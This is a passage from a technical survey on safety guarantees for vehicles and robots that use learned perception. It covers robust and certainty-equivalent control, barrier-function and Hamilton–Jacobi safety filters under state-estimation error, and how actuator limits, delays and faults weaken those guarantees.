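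Across 200 simulated runs, the robust controllers kept the system close to the training data, while two standard designs drove it away until perception failed. The standard designs were linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which assumes random, normally distributed measurement noise, and L1 control, which minimises the worst deviation under errors of a fixed maximum size.

The failure of L1 control is the more informative result, because that method is already designed for the worst sequence of errors. It fails because it assumes the size of the errors doesn't depend on where the vehicle goes. The experiments are weaker evidence for the guarantee, since the results are reported as medians and quartiles, which can hide a few bad runs. The visual odometry system may not satisfy the smoothness assumption when feature matching fails, although the researchers saw no unsafe behaviour with the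 robust controller.

*Evaluating Robust, Perception Based Control with Quadrotors* (Jarin-Lipschitz et al., 2020) applies the approach to quadrotors that estimate their position from a camera and motion sensors. These estimates drift over time, so the error can grow even when the quadrotor hovers in one place, which a slope bound based on distance alone doesn't describe.

### Collecting more data instead

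Engineers can also avoid this circular dependence by making perception accurate everywhere the vehicle might go. An ordinary controller can then treat the estimates as true, an approach called certainty equivalence. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) works out how much data is needed to make perception this accurate.

Dean and Recht use an example of an unstable plant to show why a small average error is not enough. The plant's perception is perfect within a known interval except at a single point, where the estimate is zero, so the average error over the interval is zero. But a route that passes through that point can carry the plant to the edge of the interval, where perception stops working, and the state then grows without limit.

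Their method drives the vehicle to states spread evenly over the region and records an image at each, with a noisy position measurement from another sensor. To estimate the position for a new image, it averages the recorded positions of similar images. The resulting controller performs worse than one with perfect perception, by an amount that shrinks with the number of samples N roughly as

$$N^{-1/(n+4)}$$

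where n is the number of state variables that affect the image. Halving the loss of performance therefore takes about 2ⁿ⁺⁴ times as much data. That is 64 times for a camera whose view depends only on two position coordinates, and 1,024 times for one that can move and turn freely in three dimensions. The proof also requires that no two states within the region look the same.

Dean and Recht tested this in CARLA with a simulated drone that had a downward-facing camera. The drone trained on 2,000 samples from circles of 35 to 45 m in radius. It followed an oval path inside this band, but when one half-width of the oval was reduced from 38 m to 32 m, the path left the band. The errors grew until the drone left the training region and became unstable. It briefly regained accurate perception but did not recover.

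A simulated car failed even though its path stayed within the area covered by the training data. The view from a car depends on its heading as well as its position, and the training runs covered few headings at each position. So "near the training data" has to mean near in every variable that affects the image. A mapping system that added new images to its database as it drove followed the same path successfully.

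### Extensions to nonlinear plants

Real cars and aircraft are nonlinear, so their response to an error depends on speed, heading and other variables, and no single φ describes it exactly. Sun and colleagues' 2022 method handles nonlinear plants and doesn't require the perception error to be smooth. If it can't find a safe controller, it collects more perception samples to improve its error model and tries again.

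*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends system level synthesis to plan a trajectory and design the feedback around it at the same time. The method treats the plant as linear near the trajectory and adds a bound on the error of that approximation. It computes a tube around the trajectory that should contain every possible run. A wider tube means larger approximation and perception errors, which require a wider tube, so the method looks for a tube wide enough to contain the deviations its own width allows. This is the same self-consistency condition as in the linear theorem.

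The bound on perception error is a polynomial in the state, fitted to errors on recorded images. Since the bound varies from place to place, the planner can route the vehicle through areas where perception is more accurate.

They ran each controller 750 times on each of four simulated systems. One of the alternatives planned as if perception were perfect, and the other accounted for perception errors when planning but kept no safety margin. The table gives the share of runs that violated a constraint.

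| System | VISION-SLS | Planning with perfect perception | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through areas of good and bad sensing | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car with an overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadrotor with an onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot with partial state measurements | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The safety margin matters in all four systems, but planning with perfect perception did just as well in two of them. The car's violations show that the guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. The most likely cause is the perception bound, because the fitting procedure allows some recorded errors to exceed it. The guarantee also covers only a planned manoeuvre of fixed length, while the linear theorem has no time limit.

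Leeman and colleagues report that their method kept the one-tenth-scale car used by Yang and colleagues safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% for the earlier conformal method. They also drove a small wheeled robot past obstacles using its onboard camera, and the robot stayed within the computed tubes.

All these methods require engineers to design the controller around the perception error, which is difficult if a vehicle already has a complicated or learned controller. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) and *ATOM-CBF* (2025) instead account for state-dependent errors in a safety filter. The filter leaves the controller as it is and changes only the commands that could be unsafe.

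## Safety filters that correct commands when the state is uncertain

A safety filter sits between the controller and the actuator. It checks each command against a safety condition and, if the command fails, substitutes the nearest one that passes. The controller can be anything, even an unverified neural network, because the safety proof covers only the filter and the plant. But most filters need the true state to check a command, and a system with learned perception has only an estimate.

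### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how far the system is from danger. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h in continuous time, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 (unrelated to the failure probability α in conformal prediction). h can fall quickly when the system is far from the edge of the safe set but cannot fall on the edge, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

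A function h qualifies only if every safe state has at least one command that satisfies the condition. For the braking car, the distance d to the obstacle does not qualify, because no command can stop a car travelling at 20 m/s within 20 m. Subtracting the stopping distance under full braking gives h = d − v²/15.9, which does qualify.

In most vehicle models the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition can be written as

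$$a(x) + b(x)\,u \;\ge\; 0$$

where b(x) is the effect of one unit of command on ḣ, and a(x) is the value of ḣ with no command, plus α(h(x)). A solver can find the nearest command that satisfies this in a fraction of a millisecond.

A simple example is a vehicle that moves at the velocity the controller commands, ẋ = u, and has to stay on one side of a wall, x ≥ 0. With h(x) = x and α(h) = h, the condition is u ≥ −x. The vehicle may approach the wall at up to 5 m/s when it is 5 m away and up to 1 m/s when 1 m away. If the controller always commands a faster approach, the filter holds the vehicle to this limit, so the distance shrinks as e⁻ᵗ and never reaches zero.

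Now suppose the filter uses an estimate x̂ that is 0.5 m too long. At the wall, x̂ is 0.5 m, so the filter still allows the vehicle to move forward at 0.5 m/s. Starting from 5 m away, the vehicle hits the wall after 2.4 seconds. Until then, the filter enforces its condition perfectly, but it applies that condition to an estimated position half a metre behind the vehicle's true position.

### A margin for perception error

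Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the condition. Let ε_x be a bound on the total perception error, with the subscript to distinguish it from the pixel limit ε. The command then has to satisfy

$$a(\hat{x}) + b(\hat{x})\,u \;\ge\; \varepsilon_x\,\big(L_a + L_b\,\|u\|\big)$$

where L_a and L_b limit how much a and b can change per unit of error in the state. The margin is proportional to the error bound. It also grows with the size of the command, because a vehicle that doesn't know exactly where it is doesn't know exactly what its command will do, and a command twice as large doubles that uncertainty.

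For the vehicle and the wall, a(x) = x and b(x) = 1, so L_a is 1 and L_b is 0. The condition u ≥ −x̂ becomes

$$u \;\ge\; -\hat{x} + \varepsilon_x$$

Since x̂ − ε_x is never more than the true distance, any command that passes this test also satisfies u ≥ −x. With ε_x = 0.5 m, a vehicle whose estimate is 0.5 m too long now slows to a halt at the wall. If the estimate is exact, the vehicle stops 0.5 m short. If the estimate is 0.5 m too short, the vehicle stops 1 m short, which is the largest possible gap and twice the error bound.

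The error bound can vary between readings, so a robustness certificate for the current image can supply part of it. Dean and colleagues also calculate the largest error the condition tolerates in each state. Engineers can then collect more training images for states where the tolerance is small.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch within limits. A learned model, fitted to 800 labelled images, estimated the Segway's position and pitch from a camera. An ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, with an error bound of 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above this bound, so the result depended a little on the safety margin being larger than necessary. They also estimated the constants L_a and L_b only by sampling.

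### When no command passes

A larger command helps only if its effect on h exceeds the extra margin it incurs. If |b(x̂)| is less than ε_x L_b, every increase in the command makes matters worse, and the best choice is u = 0. That passes only if the system is safe enough without any command. The measurement-robust condition therefore has a solution when

$$\varepsilon_x \;<\; \max\left\{\frac{\|b(\hat{x})\|}{L_b},\; \frac{a(\hat{x})}{L_a}\right\}$$

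Small values of b are common. For example, when a car heads straight for a lamp post, steering left helps if the post is slightly to the right and hurts if it is slightly to the left, so b passes through zero in between.

The margin can be so crude that it rules out every command even when a safe one exists. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example with a single state variable that must stay between −1 and 1. The estimate is 1, and the true value may be anything from 0.95 to 1.05. At the estimate, b is zero and a is 0.205, but the required margin is at least 0.28, so no command passes. Yet the command u = 2 satisfies the original condition at every possible true value.

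The margin fails because it combines the worst value of a with the worst value of b, even though these occur at different states. In the example, a is lowest at x = 1.05, where a positive command helps, and highest at x = 0.95, where the same command does harm that the system can tolerate. Tan and colleagues compute which pairs of a and b can occur together, enclose them in a polygon or ellipsoid, and look for a command that is safe for every pair. In their simulation of a plant with two state variables, the measurement-robust condition had no solution once the error could exceed 0.1. Their filter kept the system safe at every error size they tested.

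In other cases there really is no such command. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, consider a plant that drifts away from zero, ẋ = x + u, and has to stay between −1 and 1. They use h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h. If the estimate is 0 and the error can be up to d, the condition holds for all possible states only if

$$3d^2 + 2d\,|u| \;\le\; 1$$

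The best command is zero, and even that fails once d exceeds 0.58. A push to the left would help if the plant were on the right but make things worse if it were on the left.

A filter that checks only the current step can lead the system into a state where no command passes. In another of their examples, where the plant has two state variables, each with an error of up to 0.5, several simulated runs under the filter of Tan and colleagues reached such states. Nanayakkara and colleagues add a second barrier that keeps the system where b has a constant sign. A larger command in the right direction then helps in every possible state, so a large enough one always passes. The second barrier may need a third to protect it, and so on, but for many plants the sequence ends after a few steps. The proof covers plants with a single command and assumes that the command can be as large as necessary, which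 no real actuator allows.

Engineers often let the filter violate the safety condition slightly, at a high penalty, so that it always returns a command. This avoids a software failure, but the safety guarantee no longer applies while the filter is violating the condition.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Finding a barrier function takes insight into the plant. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability replaces this with computation. Let c(x) be the current safety margin, such as the aircraft's distance from the edge of the runway. The value function V satisfies

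$$V(x) = \min\Big\{c(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\, V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}$$

V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller always makes the best choice and the physical disturbances w are always the worst possible. The aircraft described earlier, 9.5 m from the centreline and pointing 20° outward, has a current margin of 0.5 m, but it will drift another 1.4 m even at full lock, so V is about −0.9 m. The states where V is zero or more form the largest invariant set inside the safe set.

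A computer calculates V in advance on a grid of states. With 100 values for each state variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and 10²⁴ for twelve, so the standard method works only for models with few state variables. Once V is known, the filter lets a command through if V will still be at least zero after the next step, whatever the disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes the command that makes V largest.

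### From a certificate to a steering command

GUARDIAN, the filter by Rober and colleagues, combines this method with a robustness certificate. It protects against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε. At every control step it does the following:

1. Take the received image z̃. The undisturbed image must lie within ε of it in every pixel.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's output over all images in that range.
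3. Widen the result by the bound on the clean-input error. This gives a box X̄ that contains the true state.
4. Find the worst value that the controller's command u could lead to from any state s in the box:

$$\Phi(\bar{X}, u) = \min_{s \in \bar{X},\; w} V\big(f(s,u,w)\big)$$

5. If Φ is zero or more, send the command. Otherwise send the command with the largest Φ.

Suppose CROWN bounds the estimate for the undisturbed image between 7.2 and 8.9 m left of the centreline, and estimates from undisturbed images are off by at most 0.5 m. The aircraft is then between 6.7 and 9.4 m left of the centreline. If the controller's command would be unsafe from at least one of these positions, given the possible headings, the filter steers right.

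The largest Φ may still be negative, because the box can contain states from which no command would keep the aircraft safe, and the filter can't rule them out from the image alone. But the aircraft isn't in one of those states if it has been in the invariant set so far. From its actual state, some command would keep it safe, perhaps 5° to the right. If steering further right is at least as good from every doubtful state in the box, then the full 12° is also safe from the actual one. Rober and colleagues repeat this argument at each step to prove that the aircraft never leaves the invariant set.

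### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a known limit on the attack. The taxiing test limited changes in pixel brightness to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. Fog or a sticker on the lens changes some pixels far more than that. The proof also requires a verified bound on the clean-input error, and the final guarantee is no more certain than that bound.

The most restrictive assumption is that all the states the system might be in share a safe direction. Engineers can check in advance where such a direction exists, but the filter has to check during operation that the box of possible states is small enough, because its size depends on the image. On a runway 20 m wide this is a mild requirement, since it fails only if the aircraft could be near either edge. The braking car should meet it easily, because braking harder never brings the obstacle closer. With the lamp post,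 an error of half a metre can make the safe direction unknown.

Finally, the proof covers only plants with a single command, where "further right" has an obvious meaning and the extreme setting is always the safest. A vehicle that steers and brakes at the same time has no single extreme setting, unless its motion splits into parts that each depend on one command.

### Tests of GUARDIAN

In the taxiing test, the filter had to keep the simulated aircraft on the runway while an attacker altered its camera images. It did so from a starting position at which the attack drove the aircraft off the runway when no filter was used.

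To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues simulated 100,000 sample paths with random physical disturbances, each consistent with the bounds at every step. All stayed on the runway, although the bounds extended past its edge between 233 and 236 m along it, where the filter commanded a full 12° turn to the right. The samples all come from one attacked run, so they illustrate the proof but can't be used to estimate a failure rate for other situations.

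The calculation time of 0.032 seconds per step, measured on a desktop processor, is about a third of the 0.1 seconds available.

A second test shows why it helps to compute the certificate during operation. A vehicle moved in a circle inside a 10 × 10 m area, and a learned model estimated its position and velocity from its distances to four landmarks. An attacker could change each distance by up to 0.05 m to push the vehicle outwards. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the distances contained little information about movement across that diagonal, and the attack was more effective in some places. The certified boxes were larger in those places, so the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary there. All the sampled runs with GUARDIAN were safe, while an ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi filter allowed violations. The vehicle has two commands, but its motion splits into two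 independent parts, so Rober and colleagues could build a filter for each.

GUARDIAN was also compared with three barrier-function filters on a plant with one state variable, which had to stay between −1 and 1. A disturbance of 0.1 in the sensor reading moved the state estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit and about 0.02 near the upper one.

- The measurement-robust filter was safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN. When the disturbance doubled to 0.2, it could no longer find a command that passed.
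- A robust filter with a fixed margin was equally cautious at both ends, although it needed the caution only at the lower one.
- A robust filter that adapted its margin was less cautious, but it let the state cross the lower limit.

GUARDIAN let the plant come close to the upper limit and held it back at the lower one. The example suits GUARDIAN well, because its guarantee fails only if the box comes within about 0.01 of both limits at once.

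### Adapting the margin during operation

The adaptive filter in that comparison comes from Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*. It uses a different margin:

$$a(\hat{x}) + b(\hat{x})\,u \;\ge\; \gamma_1\,\|b(\hat{x})\| + \gamma_2^2\,\|b(\hat{x})\|^2$$

The margin is zero where b is zero, so this condition has a solution wherever the ordinary one does, as long as the actuator can supply the command. However, γ₁ and γ₂ are hard to choose. To protect the original safe set, γ₁ has to be at least as large as the change in command that a perception error can cause. For example, if the command changes by up to 2 m/s per meter of error and the error can be 0.3 m, γ₁ has to be at least 0.6. With a smaller γ₁, the filter guarantees only that the system stays in a larger set, which may include part of an obstacle.

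Daş and colleagues choose new values for the two numbers at each step. They sample possible states around the estimate, calculate how much the command would differ between them, and pick the values that keep the enlargement smallest. Because they check only a sample of the possible states, the computed values may be too low.

The experiment used a tracked robot that had to drive around two obstacles on a raised platform. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the estimator's 95% confidence interval served as the error bound. With no margin, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With a fixed margin, it was safe but strayed from its reference path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for a margin that adapted to the current uncertainty. A fourth version, whose margin depended on the distance to danger but not on the current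 uncertainty, was safe in simulation but violated the safety limits on the real robot. The calculation took about 13 milliseconds per step, within the 20 available.

### Adding a statistical error bound

A filter can also take its error bound from conformal prediction. Jahanshahi and Chen compute a control barrier-value function, a version of the Hamilton–Jacobi value that also satisfies a barrier condition. They shrink the safe set by the error bound and analyse how the estimate moves instead of the true state. The filter then only has to keep the estimate inside the smaller set, so it doesn't need to search for a command that works for every possible true state.

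If the error bound holds throughout a run with probability 1 − α, the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with at least that probability. In one example, a vehicle had to pass between round obstacles 2 m in radius using noisy position measurements. Calibrating on 500 runs with the filter switched on gave an error bound of 0.074 m at the 95% level. The vehicle was safe more often than the guaranteed 95%, because other parts of the analysis assume the worst case.

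A safe command exists for every state in the certified set because the computation accounts for the actuator's limits. Larger errors shrink the set of starting states the filter can certify rather than making it fail suddenly. The method requires a known model of how the estimate changes over time. Such a model is natural for an estimator that combines successive measurements, but harder to provide for a network that processes each image separately. The calibration used random noise, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to errors caused by an attacker.

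### Caution against collisions

One group of filters checks the safety condition at the estimated state and adds a margin. This is fast, but the margin may be too small. The other group searches for one command that is safe for every possible state, which can leave the vehicle stuck in front of an obstacle when it is unclear which way around is safe.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, propose a compromise. Their condition uses the lowest value of a over all possible states, but the value of b at the estimate:

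$$\min_{s \in \bar{X}} a(s) + b(\hat{x})\,u \;\ge\; 0$$

The vehicle therefore commits to going round the obstacle on the side the estimate suggests. The remaining risk is that the command has a different effect from the true state than from the estimated one. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate whether the condition leaves enough room to cover that difference and, if so, certify the command as safe. A second version, which has no formal guarantee, replaces the minimisation with a small neural network that predicts the margin. The network first learns to imitate the exact calculation, then is adjusted on simulated runs to remove unnecessary caution.

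The filters were compared on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables that had to fly past an obstacle of radius 0.25 m. Each percentage comes from 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Collisions or other violations, error level 0.1 | Collisions or other violations, error level 0.3 | Goal not reached in time, error level 0.3 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
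| Robust, small fixed margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust, large fixed margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Robust, adaptive margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Safe for every possible state (Tan and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Lowest a, estimated b | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The robust filters performed similarly at the lower error level, so a test with only small errors would not help much in choosing between them. At the higher level, avoiding collisions added little flight time. Successful flights averaged 4.56 seconds with the learned margin and 4.50 seconds with the ordinary barrier function.

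GUARDIAN is missing from the table because its grid can't handle twelve variables. In a simpler test, with a vehicle moving in two dimensions, it collided with the obstacle and failed to reach the goal in many runs. The possible states lay on both sides of the obstacle, so no direction was safe for all of them, and the failures therefore don't contradict GUARDIAN's proof. But a filter that works well for keeping an aircraft on a runway may be unsuitable for steering it around an obstacle there.

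Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In the planar test, which the quadrotor test repeats, the error was also drawn at random for each run and held constant. An attacker could vary the error during a run, for example by moving the apparent obstacle to the other side just as the vehicle commits to a direction. The learned margin may be especially unreliable against such an attack because it was also trained on constant errors.

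Rober and colleagues then tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot walking past two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with the learned margin and in seven of ten with an ordinary barrier function. If the two filters were equally safe, a result at least this favourable to the learned margin would occur by chance about one time in ten. The researchers had measured the drift beforehand and set the error bound to cover it, so the experiment tested how the filter performs with a correct bound and did not address the harder task of finding one.

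Another option is to correct the estimate before the controller uses it, as Miao and colleagues did in fog and rain. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) considers both this and filtering commands, for small drones that must keep apart when satellite navigation is poor. Correcting the estimate leaves the final choice of command to the controller, so a safety proof must also cover the controller.

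## How actuator limits, delays and faults weaken the guarantee

A safety filter can choose the right command and the vehicle can still crash, because the brakes are worn or respond late. The plant does not receive the command u itself. It receives u_act, the action that the actuator delivers:

$$x(k+1) = f(x(k),\, u_{\text{act}}(k),\, w(k))$$

The two can differ in several ways.

| Limitation | What the actuator delivers, u_act(k) | Example |
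|---|---|---|
| Saturation | u(k), cut off at the limits u_min and u_max | Steering reaches full lock at 12° |
| Rate limit | The value nearest to u(k) that the actuator can reach from u_act(k − 1) in one step | Brake pressure takes time to build up |
| Delay | u(k − m) | The command takes effect m steps late |
| Wear or partial failure | g·u(k) + u₀ | Brakes lose force (g below 1), or steering pulls to one side (u₀ not zero) |

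*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) uses the last model for simulated robots, with g between 0.4 and 0.9 or a constant offset. The controller isn't told about the fault. The effect also depends on which actuator fails. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a four-legged robot's motors lose power at random, and knee faults are generally the hardest to handle. They often force the robot to walk on three legs, while a leg with a hip fault can still help with balance.

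Delay can make a stable loop unstable. Suppose a controller corrects 120% of a vehicle's deviation from its path at each step. A deviation of 1 m becomes −0.2 m, then 0.04 m, and soon disappears. If each command takes effect one step late, the same controller swings the vehicle 1.4 m to one side of the path, then 1.9 m to the other, then 2.6 m to the first side again, and the swings keep growing.

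Delay also makes verification harder, because commands issued but not yet applied become part of the state. For the braking car, a delay of 0.1 s is two frames, which adds two variables to the existing two. A grid with 100 values per variable then grows from 10,000 points to 100 million.

### The stopping-distance budget

In the braking example, as Akinwande and colleagues define it, a command changes the car's speed in the same time step, with no delay, rate limit or fault. A proof about that model doesn't cover a car with slow or weak brakes. To allow for them, the controller has to brake fully as soon as its distance estimate falls to

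$$\hat{d} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,\tau + E$$

where a is the deceleration under full braking, τ is the total delay and E is the largest amount by which the estimate can exceed the true distance.

The benchmark's full deceleration is 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s takes 25.2 m. The table adds a delay of 0.1 s and an overestimate of 2 m, then repeats the calculation for a car that can brake at only 70% of that rate (5.55 m/s²).

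| | Full deceleration | 70% of full deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 25.2 m | 36.0 m |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Distance overestimated by 2 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Total | 29.2 m | 40.0 m |

The delay figure assumes that the car keeps its speed until the brakes respond. In the benchmark, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even without braking, so the delay actually adds about 1.4 m. The 70% figure applies to a slippery road, which limits the total deceleration. A fault that weakens only the brakes would leave a deceleration of 2.53 + 0.7 × 5.40 = 6.31 m/s² and a braking distance of 31.7 m. Brakes that take 0.2 s to reach full force add about as much distance as a delay of 0.1 s.

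If the controller assumes full deceleration but the car achieves only 70%, the car can hit the obstacle at 11 m/s, more than half its original speed. Even a 10% loss of deceleration leads to an impact at 6.3 m/s.

Engineers have to allow for perception and actuator errors together, because both use up the same spare distance. Suppose the obstacle comes into view 30 m ahead, which leaves 4.8 m to spare with full deceleration. A distance error of 4.8 m would use all of that, and so would a brake delay of 0.24 s. If the perception team allows the first and the brake team allows the second, each design would be safe if the other part were perfect, but together they need 34.8 m.

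The two kinds of error can also make each other worse. If the network's error can be up to 10% of the true distance, a car with full deceleration must start braking 27.2 m from the obstacle, where the error can be 2.7 m. With 70% of that deceleration, it must start at 38.0 m, where the error can be 3.8 m.

More accurate perception can't make up for every loss of braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s with only 70% of full deceleration can't stop in time if the obstacle becomes visible at 30 m, even with perfect perception and no delay, so it has to drive more slowly. With the same delay and overestimate as in the table, its highest safe speed is 17.1 m/s, compared with 20.3 m/s at full deceleration.

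### How limits shrink the invariant set

The same reasoning applies to any plant with momentum. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, considers a vehicle at distance p from a wall, approaching at speed v, whose acceleration can't exceed u_max. It can avoid the wall only if

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2\,u_{\max}}$$

so halving the available braking doubles the distance needed. A barrier function based on the wrong u_max will ask for braking that the vehicle can't deliver. Kim therefore calls a function only a candidate until someone has verified the barrier condition under the real limits.

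Kim also criticises demonstrations on vehicles that stop as soon as the command is zero. The vehicle-and-wall example used earlier to introduce safety filters has such a vehicle. These demonstrations illustrate the effect of a perception error well, but we can learn little from them about a car, which keeps moving after the controller commands a stop.

Unstable plants have a similar limit. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, consider the plant ẋ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, which has to stay at or below x = 2. At x = 2 the plant drifts outward at a rate of 2 and the strongest command cancels only half of that, so the plant leaves the safe set. Only states up to x = 1 are recoverable. If the actuator weakens to 70%, this limit falls to 0.7. If the estimate can also be 0.2 too low, the controller has to push back with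 full force by the time the estimate reaches 0.5.

### Input-constrained barrier functions

Agrawal and Panagou's method finds a smaller set that the actuator can defend. It starts with an ordinary barrier function h and asks where even the worst allowed command would satisfy the barrier condition:

$$b_1(x) = \min_{u}\big[\dot{h}(x,u) + \alpha_0(h(x))\big]$$

In the example, h = 2 − x. With α₀(h) = 2h, the worst command is u = 1, which gives b₁ = 3 − 3x. This is nonnegative when x ≤ 1. The filter then uses b₁ as its barrier, and u = −1 is always strong enough to keep the plant in the set x ≤ 1.

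The resulting set depends on the choice of α₀. With α₀(h) = h, the set ends at 0.5, which is smaller than necessary. With α₀(h) = 5h, it ends at 1.5, where the actuator is too weak. The engineer then has to apply the same step to b₁ to get a smaller set. The engineer still has to check the final set, which can be difficult for plants with many variables.

Agrawal and Panagou tested the input-constrained filter on a simulated car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front and could brake at no more than 0.25 g. An ordinary barrier filter, with its output cut off at that limit, started braking at 5.0 s, reached the limit at 5.9 s and then violated the safety distance. The input-constrained filter started braking at 2.9 s and remained safe. Both filters used the exact state, and Agrawal and Panagou left robustness to noise for future work.

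### Backup controllers

Another approach is to keep a fixed emergency manoeuvre ready, such as braking fully in a straight line. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, describe how a filter can use one. At each control step, the filter:

1. simulates the backup controller from the current state for T seconds;
2. checks that the simulated vehicle stays safe throughout;
3. checks that it ends in a small set where the backup controller is known to keep it safe indefinitely, such as standing still;
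4. limits the actual command so that these conditions continue to hold.

The backup controller's commands respect the actuator's limits, so the filter never relies on braking that the vehicle can't deliver. T has to be long enough to finish the manoeuvre. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 2.5 s at full deceleration and 3.6 s at 70%. To account for perception error and delay, the simulation should start from the worst state the vehicle could be in when the command takes effect, and it should assume the weakest brakes the design allows for.

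A safe set based on a single backup controller leaves out states from which a different manoeuvre would work. For example, a car too close to an obstacle to stop might still be able to swerve. Ong and colleagues combine the safe sets of several backup controllers, so a state counts as safe if at least one of them works from there. In simulations of spacecraft with tightly limited actuators, this significantly enlarged the safe operating region. However, they check each simulated trajectory only at discrete times and assume it stays safe in between.

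### Computing time is delay

While a filter calculates, the vehicle keeps moving under the previous command. The filter that Daş and colleagues ran on a tracked robot takes about 13 ms per step, and Tan and colleagues' filter takes 45 ms. A car at 20 m/s would travel 0.26 m and 0.9 m in those times. Capturing the image, running the network and sending the command also take time, and the allowance for delay has to use the longest total rather than the average.

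More computation can therefore make the car less safe. If a tighter robustness certificate reduces δ by 0.5 m but takes an extra 0.05 s to compute, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 1 m during the added delay, for a net loss of 0.5 m. Engineers can recover part of the loss by using the plant model to predict where the car will be when the command takes effect. The prediction is only as accurate as the model, including its description of the actuator.

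### Learned actuator models

Some actuators are too complicated to describe with a simple formula. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) faced this problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors drive its joints through springs. Using data collected in less than four minutes, they trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its current velocity and position error and the values of both 0.01 s and 0.02 s earlier. This history lets the network account for delays that aren't measured directly.

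A walking controller trained in a simulator that included the network worked on the real robot. With controllers trained using an ideal actuator model, or a detailed formula that the team had tuned for over a week, the robot couldn't take a step without falling. Its limbs shook violently, probably because these models did not represent the delays properly.

The network's average error was 0.740 N·m on data like its training data and 0.966 N·m when the trained controllers were walking. The average errors of an ideal-actuator model were 3.55 and 5.74 N·m. The 31% increase in the network's error resembles the problem with perception errors, where a new controller takes the vehicle to states that the calibration data did not cover.

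Actuator networks are still in use, for example to train a Unitree Go1 robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026). In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a network predicts only a correction to a standard motor model. Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, extended the idea to an arm with air-powered muscles and no torque sensors. Their network learns from the arm's movements, using the relation

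$$e_q = \Delta t^2\, M^{-1} e_\tau$$

where e_τ is the error in the predicted torques, e_q is the resulting error in the joint positions one time step Δt later, and M describes the arm's inertia. For a single joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², a torque error of 1 N·m moves the prediction by only 0.0002° in one 2 ms step. If the error persists for a second, the prediction is off by about 29°. Schneider and colleagues also train five networks and pick one at random at each simulated step, so that the controller can't come to depend on the mistakes of any one of them.

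A simple formula can predict actuator torque better than a neural network when data is scarce. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula with four constants to 20 seconds of data from a robot weighing over 300 kg. The formula's typical torque error was 7 to 11 N·m, compared with 27 to 58 N·m for three kinds of network trained on the same data. The networks also gave unreasonable predictions for falls and impacts, which the data hardly covered. Twenty seconds is very little data for a network, so the comparison doesn't show that formulas are better in general. The formula also doesn't account for wear.

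A safety proof requires a bound on the actuator model's error, rather than an average, because the error acts as another physical disturbance. If a model of the braking car overestimates its deceleration by 5%, the car needs 1.3 m more than predicted to stop from 20 m/s.

### Commands that chatter

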